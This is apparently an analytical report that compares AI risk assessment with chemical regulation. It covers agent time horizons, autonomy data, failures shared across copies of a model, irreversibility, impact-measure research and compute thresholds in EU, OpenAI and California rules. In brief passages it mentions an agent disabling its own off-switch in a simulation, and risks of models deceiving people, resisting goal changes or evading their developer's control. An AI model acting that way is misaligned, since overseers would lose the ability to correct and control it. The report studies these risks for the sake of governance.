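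METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November and includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. Most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, because few people have done them.

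The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

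Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. The increase in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much smaller than the increase from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although task length grows tenfold in both cases.

Time horizons are far shorter on work that a computer cannot easily check. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

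Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections based on METR's chart with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam put the real time horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The projections were roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Both sets of figures may be right for their own tasks, because METR's original tasks are self-contained and well specified, while a company's research depends on context that the model may lack. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do alone therefore also has to specify the kind of work.

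### What people let agents do alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much independence people give AI agents. The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its programming agent, and from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but see only single actions in the API. Claude models classified the records because privacy rules kept staff from reading them.

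The median time that Claude Code worked before stopping was about 45 seconds. The longest stretches, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that it came partly from better models and partly from users giving the agent more freedom as they came to trust it.

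New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. A measure that counts only approvals would therefore overstate how much control people had given up.

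On the public API, Anthropic examined almost a million actions:

- 80 per cent came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way.
- 0.8 per cent seemed to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The first two figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Human involvement was also less common in harder work, falling from 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67 per cent on highly complex ones.

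Claude also scored groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and the more autonomous actions were not always riskier. Automatic checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory, which can cause an explosion even when the agent follows explicit instructions, scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk.

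Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what its models can handle and what people let them do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person almost 5 hours, yet even the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted well under an hour. The comparison is only suggestive, because METR's figure measures task difficulty and the Claude Code figure measures elapsed time. Anthropic also sells these agents and studied only its own customers. About half of those customers' API actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are fairly easy to find.

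Because of the overhang, users can quickly give an existing model more autonomy just by changing a setting. Anthropic calls autonomy a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product. Testing before release can therefore show roughly what a model could do on its own, but not what thousands of customers will later allow it to do.

### Measuring scale

The numbers of users, running copies and actions measure different aspects of scale. The number of users measures how many people a fault could reach, but not how much they depend on the system. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and put average use at 20 hours a week per user. One user at that level may trigger more actions than hundreds of people who occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

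Running copies show how much work a system can do at one moment. A company can load the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, onto many computers at once. The number of copies at work follows from the number of actions and the time each one takes. If agents take 10 million actions a day and each lasts 10 seconds, then

10,000,000 × 10 / 86,400 ≈ 1,160 copies

are working at an average moment, since a day has 86,400 seconds.

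Actions per day are the most useful count for estimating damage, because each action is a chance to make a mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count requests easily, as a chemical company can count tonnes, but it may be unable to count agents. Anthropic, for example, cannot reliably tell which API requests belong to the same agent session. Nobody can count the actions of a model that people run on their own computers.

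#### A rare failure among many users

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerously wrong answer once in a million exchanges, and 1.2 billion people each have one exchange with it a week:

1,200,000,000 × 1 / 1,000,000 = 1,200 cases a week

That is more than 62,000 cases a year, or ten times as many with ten exchanges per person. Although the fault would cause failures every day at this scale, the developer could easily have missed it before release, because a test with 100,000 exchanges would have only a 10 per cent chance of producing even one failure. A 95 per cent chance would require about 3 million exchanges.

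#### Lasting errors from agents

Suppose that agents take 10 million actions a day, that 0.1 per cent of these are wrong, and that people cannot undo 1 per cent of the wrong ones:

- wrong actions: 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000 a day
- lasting errors: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 a day

The other 9,900 daily errors behave like a short-lived chemical. If people find and repair half of the outstanding ones every 2 days, the build-up equation gives a steady backlog of 9,900 × 2 / ln 2, or about 28,600. The lasting errors have no half-life, so they keep accumulating at 100 a day and outnumber the repairable backlog after about nine and a half months.

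Anthropic found that 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible, which is close to the assumed 1 per cent. If the same share of the 10 million actions is irreversible and these go wrong as often as the rest, they produce 80 lasting errors a day. The real number could be lower if agents or their users take more care before an irreversible step. Many of the errors would be trivial, such as a badly worded email.

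### Why copies fail together

These averages do not show whether the failures are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI systems to check prescriptions, and each system has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. On average, one hospital a day has a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the hospitals use the same model and a single fault disables every copy, all 1,000 fail together on one day in 1,000, on average, and none fail on the other days. The average is still one failure a day, but hospitals could not help one another on the day they all failed.

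Copies of a model can fail together because they have the same weights. A misleading document or malicious instruction that fools one copy will probably fool many others. Different instructions and randomness in the output make this less likely but do not remove the shared weakness. Copies hosted by one company can also fail together when it installs a faulty update.

Researchers call the wide use of the same or similar models "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than a variety of less accurate judges, because its errors are correlated. For example, if every employer screens applicants with the same model, anyone it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere.

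Using models from different companies helps only if their errors differ. Suppose two models check each other's work and each misses 5 per cent of errors. If p is the share that each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If their errors are uncorrelated, both models miss the same 0.25 per cent of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 2.6 per cent, about ten times as many. The second model is still useful, but much less so than one would expect from its own error rate.

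*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were highly correlated, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Each model estimated the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Possible reasons for the correlation include overlapping training data, similar training methods and similar architectures.

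Part of that correlation comes from how the study defined errors. Two forecasters who know nothing and independently guess close to 50 per cent every time would both be far too low whenever an event happened and far too high whenever it did not, so their errors would be almost perfectly correlated. The result shows that the models tend to be wrong about the same events, but it does not separate the effect of shared flaws from that of events anyone would find hard to predict.

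*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general criticism that the amount of excess agreement depends on which models and questions researchers choose and on how much agreement they would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly. If they were independent and all questions were equally hard, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of them. If instead each model answered 95 per cent correctly on an easy half of the questions and 45 per cent on a hard half, the expected agreement would rise to about 70 per cent, solely because the questions differ in difficulty.

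This matters more for finding the cause of correlated errors than for using a second model as a safeguard. If both models fail on the hard cases, the safeguard fails there too, whatever the reason. The evidence therefore supports caution about counting several models as independent checks, but it does not give a single correlation that an evaluator could apply to every system.

### Three kinds of irreversibility

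#### Actions that nobody can undo

An AI agent can delete a file, make a payment or reveal a secret. Whether people can undo the damage depends on the circumstances as well as the action. The owner of a deleted file can easily restore it from a backup, but if backups are kept for 30 days and the owner notices the deletion after 40, the file is gone. The total damage from an error depends on how long people take to notice and repair it, so better monitoring can make some actions more reversible in practice.

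Evaluators could measure both times by planting errors in a test system and recording how long staff take to find and correct them. Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent is cruder, because Claude judged each action from its immediate context, without information on whether anyone later reversed it. Irreversibility also differs from severity. An email to a customer counts as irreversible even if it does no harm, and a power cut can kill people even if engineers restore the supply within hours.

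#### Released model weights

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can correct a fault in every copy or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, as some companies do, it can later release a better version but cannot make people delete the old one. Users can also retrain the downloaded model to remove its safeguards.

Model weights released to a limited group can spread beyond it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Theft has the same effect as publication, so irreversibility also depends on how well developers secure unreleased weights.

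Publishing a model's weights is the easiest form of irreversibility to assess, because the company knows beforehand that it will not be able to recall them. The assessment can then focus on what anyone could do with the model, including after retraining it. Releasing a weak model is just as permanent as releasing a powerful one, but has much smaller consequences. Open weights also have benefits, since outside researchers can study the model in detail and users can keep running it if the company closes or raises its prices.

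#### Dependence that is costly to unwind

People can also come to depend on a system they could in principle switch off. A company may dismiss the staff who used to do the work, programmers may lose practice, and other firms may build products that need the service. This resembles the lock-in that Scheringer and colleagues describe for chemicals, where exposure is hard to end because industries rely on the substance. Feng and colleagues list the loss of human skills and critical thinking among the more gradual harms of autonomous AI.

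Dependence has no standard measure. The 20 hours a week that people spend with Claude Code show heavy use, but a programmer might manage well without it. A more direct test would be to switch the system off for a day and record which tasks stop, how many errors people make and how long they take to catch up. The test works only while some people still know how to do the job, so an organisation would have to start testing before it became dependent.

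### Penalising irreversible change without naming harms

Some researchers tried to build general caution about irreversibility into reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A robot rewarded only for delivering a box may break a vase on the way. Designers cannot list every such harm in advance, so the researchers used an impact measure, a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings. Like a persistence limit for chemicals, this penalty does not depend on identifying a specific harm first.

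#### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. It penalises an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. The agent's world has N possible states, and R is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how easily the agent can get from one state to another. It is 0 if the agent can never get there. The penalty is

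(1 / N) × Σ max(0, R from the baseline − R from the current state)

where the sum covers every state, and the baseline is the situation the agent would otherwise be in.

Suppose a room has ten states, all easy to reach, and pushing a box into a corner makes four of them permanently unreachable. The penalty is 4 / 10 = 0.4. If the designer gives the penalty a weight of 2, the agent loses 0.8 points for the push. A detour that loses 0.2 points is then the better choice, even though the designer wrote no rule about corners.

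The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting situation, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that people make, such as a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent may undo what it has achieved. For example, it could take a vase off a belt to earn a reward, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in small simulated worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

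#### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed a related method, attainable utility preservation, and published it in 2020. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, which could be random, and penalised any action that changed how well it could achieve them:

penalty = average of |value after acting − value after doing nothing|

Suppose an agent could score 5, 8 and 2 on three extra goals if it did nothing, and 5, 3 and 4 if it acted. The changes are 0, 5 and 2, so the penalty is their average, 7 / 3, or about 2.3. This method penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that greatly increases its ability to achieve many different goals may be gaining power its designers did not intend. In one simulated world, the penalty stopped an agent from disabling its own off-switch.

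#### What followed

Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then applied the method to SafeLife, a larger simulated world where patterns grow and die by simple rules. A single random extra goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while still doing its task. Also in 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed rewarding agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a program to judge which of two observations came first. If the order is obvious, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, an agent with this program learned to avoid moves that would leave it stuck.

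All these experiments used games and small simulations, where an agent could repeat its actions many times and "doing nothing" had a clear meaning. An agent that manages a company's email has neither advantage, and failing to reply can also cause damage. Developers of language-model agents have relied more on practical safeguards, such as approval before risky actions, limited permissions, backups and isolated test computers.

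The impact measures also shared a problem with chemical law, in that a lasting effect is not always a harmful one. Sand and water persist without being pollutants, and almost every action permanently changes something, if only the position of some dust. A designer therefore has to decide which changes count, which requires some of the judgement about harm that the method was meant to avoid.

### Comparison with the chemical properties

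Irreversibility most resembles persistence, since both determine how long damage lasts and whether it accumulates. A laboratory can estimate a chemical's half-life before the chemical goes on sale, but the irreversibility of an AI agent's actions depends on the tools, backups and monitoring around the agent, which the model's developer may never see.

Released weights are a closer match to persistent pollutants, because their permanence is known in advance. But they don't become dilute as they spread, as a chemical does, because every copy is complete and anyone can make more. However, weights do nothing until somebody runs them, whereas a toxic molecule can act on any living thing that takes it in.

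The scale of an AI system's deployment closely resembles a chemical's tonnage. A company can measure either without knowing of any harm, either can grow after approval, and limits that apply to each firm separately can miss the total. The main difference is that copies of a model share faults and repairs, so a company can correct a hosted model everywhere with one update, while a manufacturer cannot change the molecules it has already released. An AI service can also grow much faster than a chemical factory, so a year-old count may be of little use.

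Autonomy has no good chemical counterpart. Bioaccumulation is perhaps the nearest, because it brings a substance from the surroundings into the body, and autonomy lets a model's error reach the outside world without a person to stop it. Errors can also compound, so an agent with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. But levels of autonomy are only ranks, so level 4 is not twice level 2, whereas a bioconcentration factor is a ratio that assessors can multiply along a food chain.

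Unlike a chemical's bioconcentration factor, an AI system's autonomy can also be reduced at once if its owner requires approval for each action. And more autonomy does not always mean more harm. Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for users to understand, they may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

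## Where AI rules already use generic criteria

Legislators and AI companies already include versions of autonomy, scale and irreversibility in their rules. Most of these rules use the properties to judge an already named risk. In a few cases, a generic measure alone can place a model under extra duties.

### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. A company that supplies a system for one of these uses must manage the system's risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

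Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list under two conditions. The use must belong to an area that Annex III already names, such as employment, education or law enforcement. It must also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the risk from the uses already listed. For the second condition, the Commission has to consider eleven criteria, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* gives their wording. Several of them are amplifiers:

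- **Scale:** how far the system "has been used or is likely to be used", and whether the harm could affect many people.
- **Autonomy:** how far the system acts autonomously, and "the possibility for a human to override a decision".
- **Irreversibility:** whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available to correct it.
- **Dependence:** whether people can reasonably opt out of the outcome.

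The other criteria include harm the system has already caused, the vulnerability of the people affected and the benefits of using it. The article gives no numbers or weights, so the Commission could add a use in which the system has little autonomy or decline to add one in which it has a lot.

The test of irreversibility distinguishes between harms less than it seems to, because an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Article 7 concerns only systems that threaten those interests, so nearly every harm the Commission considers will count as not easily reversible. If an employer's system violates an applicant's rights by rejecting them unfairly, the harm falls into this category whether the employer corrects the mistake within an hour or never notices it.

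The amplifiers also matter only within the areas listed in Annex III. Suppose an agent manages the private email of 50 million people without asking for approval, and nobody can retract what it sends. The Commission could not use Article 7 to add this use to the high-risk list unless it fitted one of those areas.

None of this has been tried in practice. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 7 unchanged but postponed the rules on high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for Annex III uses, including Article 7, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

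### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

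A model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's copy of the law as of 27 July 2026. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

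A developer can estimate the first figure before training begins. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

so the law would presume that it has high-impact capabilities. This is the closest the AI Act comes to hazard-agnostic screening, because the duties begin before anyone has shown that the model can do anything dangerous. The presumption is weaker than a vPvB finding, however. A developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, whereas a chemical company cannot escape the vPvB category by showing that its substance has low toxicity.

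For the second route, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. They include:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data and the amount of training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to
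- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption covers only one criterion and does not by itself put the model in the systemic-risk class. The law sets no threshold for the number of end-users. Its list of criteria also omits irreversibility, so the Commission does not have to consider whether a developer could withdraw the model if something went wrong, which depends heavily on whether the developer has published the weights.

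The Commission's AI Act Service Desk advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. But *Recital 111* of the AI Act calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so a high level of autonomy doesn't automatically lead to designation.

The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

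By then the threshold was already old. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that tens of models would soon pass the limit. The Commission had not committed to changing it, and the figure was still 10²⁵ in the July text. The second route has also received little attention. An internal document from February listed the criteria for designating models among the Commission's lower-priority tasks, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

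### The Code of Practice

The AI Act leaves open how a developer should assess systemic risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act.

The first appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security separates the sources of risk from the risks themselves. It divides the sources into three groups:

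- **Capabilities**, including the ability to operate autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and evade human oversight.
- **Propensities**, meaning how a model tends to behave, such as a tendency to deceive people or resist changes to its goals.
- **Affordances**, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do. These include its access to tools, computing power and physical systems, how easily it can run in many copies, how the company releases it, how closely people oversee it, and the number of business users and end-users.

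The code's treatment of autonomy fits the evidence on deployed agents better than Annex XIII's does. Annex XIII mentions autonomy only as something to consider when evaluating capabilities. The code includes it as an ability of the model and also, where it covers human oversight, as a feature of the deployment, which a customer can change without changing the model.

Irreversibility appears in another part of the appendix, which describes the nature of systemic risks. A risk may be more serious if it grows with the model's reach, develops faster than people can respond, sets off other failures or is difficult or impossible to reverse.

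None of these features triggers a duty by itself. A company that has signed the code must always assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and use the lists of sources and characteristics to decide which are systemic. It then describes how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. A company that finds its model highly autonomous and widely used must still connect those facts to a particular risk. If it cannot think of one, the code does not separately require it to limit the model's autonomy or reach.

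The code also has less legal force than a technical standard. The Digital Omnibus describes the legal effect of such codes as limited because following one does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

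### OpenAI's criteria for choosing risks

Some developers have their own rules for deciding which dangers to test for. OpenAI calls its rules the Preparedness Framework. The second version, from April 2025, sets five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI makes the capability behind it a "tracked category":

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm |
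| Measurable | Evaluations can closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Net new | People could not already cause it, at that scale or cost, with the tools available before advanced AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent or repair it once it begins |

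Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests models for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities before deploying them. If a model reaches the "high" level in any of these categories, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before release. At the "critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

A risk must meet five conditions to be listed, and the last is that its harm either strikes at once or cannot be repaired. Irreversibility alone is therefore not enough to put a risk on the list. The last condition mainly excludes harms that develop slowly enough for society to respond. A gradual loss of programmers' skills would probably be excluded, unless nobody could restore them.

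A harm that nobody has thought of cannot meet the first criterion, plausibility. Had the same rule applied to chemicals in 1973, CFCs would have met the irreversibility criterion but failed on plausibility, because nobody had yet described how they destroy ozone. Unlike hazard-agnostic screening, which uses amplifiers such as irreversibility to prepare for unknown dangers, the framework uses irreversibility only to sort known ones.

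OpenAI also no longer tracks "model autonomy" as a separate category, as it did in the first version of the framework, from December 2023. In the second version, it moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to "research categories", which it studies but which do not yet meet the five criteria.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It combines one threshold for the model with another for the company:

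| Who is covered | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state |
| Large frontier developer | The same, and annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise the risk assessments for each model, and report to the state on risks from using models internally |

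The compute figure includes the original training, later fine-tuning and other material changes. The model in the earlier example, with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but would fall below California's threshold.

These thresholds decide who has to act, but the law also defines what the large developers must look for. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

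- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or commits an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item covers named harms only when the model acts autonomously. It includes a cyberattack that a model carries out alone, but not one in which a criminal directs the model at every step.

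The words "single incident" also limit the role of scale. If a rare fault in a widely used assistant injured thousands of people, each in a separate incident, the total would not meet the law's definition. Widespread use can do much of its damage through small, separate incidents like these.

### Compute thresholds and tonnage bands

Compute thresholds resemble the tonnage bands in REACH. A company knows its own figure without running safety tests, and more duties apply as the figure rises. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add a step below the EU's threshold by treating 10²³ operations as a sign that a model that can generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Officials in both fields also chose round numbers without evidence that danger begins there. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) looked at the threshold of 10²⁶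 operations in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill vetoed in 2024, and found no research showing that models above it are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. The bill's supporters mostly meant the threshold as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

However, tonnage measures how much of a substance a company puts on the market, while training compute measures the computation used to make a model. Training compute stays the same whether one person uses the model or a billion do, so the user numbers in Annex XIII are a closer match for tonnage.

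Training compute is therefore a convenient proxy for capability rather than strictly an amplifier, much as log Kow is a convenient proxy for the bioconcentration factor. Log Kow did not help predict the bioaccumulation of PFOS, and compute has a similar weakness, because it tracks capability best when larger training runs are the main way to make models more capable.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering, and it performs better with more computing power while it answers, which does not count as training compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train but outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. A system could also combine dozens of small models, each below the threshold, just as several firms can each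 stay below a REACH tonnage band.

A compute threshold also becomes outdated in a way that a tonnage band does not. Ten tonnes of a given chemical will have the same effect in 20 years, but the same amount of compute will produce better models as methods improve. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in four years with about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU's threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can also train models above the threshold, so it can cover many ordinary models that are far behind the best and that nobody is worried about.

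Training compute is harder to measure than the weight of a chemical. Developers often use one model to write training data for another, and the recitals of the AI Act count this as part of the training compute. If a model takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and another 2 × 10²⁴ to generate its data, including the second figure puts it over the EU threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask how to count a failed training run that a developer restarts, or a model that keeps learning after release. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could choose methods that keep them just below the limit.

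### The case against technical proxies

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly against rules based on technical properties. The same model can write children's stories, draft contracts or help a bank choose borrowers, and each use has different risks. A rule for all of these uses can rely only on what they share, such as the model's size or training compute. These properties are easy to measure but are poor indicators of most harms. A compute threshold can miss a program that spreads misinformation but needs little computing power, and catch a harmless climate model that needs a lot.

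Companies can also switch to a technique that the rule does not cover. Wang and colleagues give an example from EU law on genetically modified crops, which targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may be at least as risky. This resembles regrettable substitution in chemicals.

Wang and colleagues would regulate the uses and consequences of AI in most cases. They accept technical proxies only if three conditions hold:

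1. Rules about uses and consequences cannot practically deal with the risk.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Irreversibility supports the first condition, because penalties after the event do little good if nobody can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues compare this with nuclear safety, where governments control materials and facilities instead of waiting for an accident.

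The second condition conflicts with hazard-agnostic screening because it requires evidence of a particular risk. It is also hard to reconcile with their own view of catastrophic AI risks. They consider these risks a reason to act in advance, even though there is little or no historical data on them and estimating their probability is therefore nearly impossible. The main point to settle is therefore how much evidence makes such a risk "plausible", which their conditions do not specify.

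Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at how people use a model. Their criticism is therefore also stronger against training compute and model size, which are properties of the model alone, than against the number of users, the degree of human oversight and the possibility of correcting an error, which depend on use.

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan respond differently to the weakness of compute thresholds. They propose applying the rules for the most advanced AI to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. In their example, a company would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to do so in the current one.

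Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two approaches in American law. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, because a company's later actions do not usually make a drug more dangerous once it has left the factory. They supervise banks as companies, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Most chemical rules follow the approach used for medicines, since a substance has the same half-life whoever makes it, while a developer can change a hosted model or its safeguards at any time.

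Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Company-wide rules can cover all these cases.

The proposal would also avoid having to define a "new" model. A developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report separately before a major decision, such as releasing a model or giving an existing one new tools.

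Ball and Ramakrishnan considered making dangerous abilities the trigger for regulation, but worried that a company could then avoid regulation by not looking for them. Chemical companies face a similar incentive to avoid testing when each extra test gives a substance another chance to exceed a limit. A threshold based on research spending removes this incentive, because testing less thoroughly for danger lowers a company's spending only by the cost of the tests.

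Part of their case for company-wide rules depends on scale rather than dangerous abilities. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one system, an attack that makes it malfunction could do great damage, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. But research spending is only a rough guide to this reliance. A company could spend billions on a model it has not yet released, while another could serve millions of users with a cheap model it downloaded.

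California's SB 53, adopted a few months after the proposal, is a partial version of it. The law considers a developer's revenue only if the developer has trained a model above the compute threshold, so it keeps the problems of counting compute. It also uses revenue instead of research spending, so a start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales would be covered under the sample rule but would not count as a large developer in California.

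Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that few companies are large enough to try. California's law counts the revenue of affiliates for a similar reason.

The second objection is harder to answer. If dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a threshold based on spending will miss the small developers that make them, just as tonnage bands can miss very persistent chemicals made in small amounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting essential infrastructure against AI misuse, and argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules.

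## Whether AI evaluation should weigh generic amplifiers

Several writers have already compared AI with hazardous substances, but they draw different lessons about how to regulate it.

### Published comparisons with chemicals

In a 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, Dodds took REACH as a model for regulating AI. Under REACH's principle of "no data, no market", a company must supply safety data before it sells a chemical, and companies that register the same substance share test results and costs. For well-defined uses of AI, such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles, Dodds suggested that companies similarly register their systems, test them by agreed methods and share data. *AI Model Registries* (2024) developed the idea of registration, drawing on American registers of food facilities, medical devices and dangerous pathogens.

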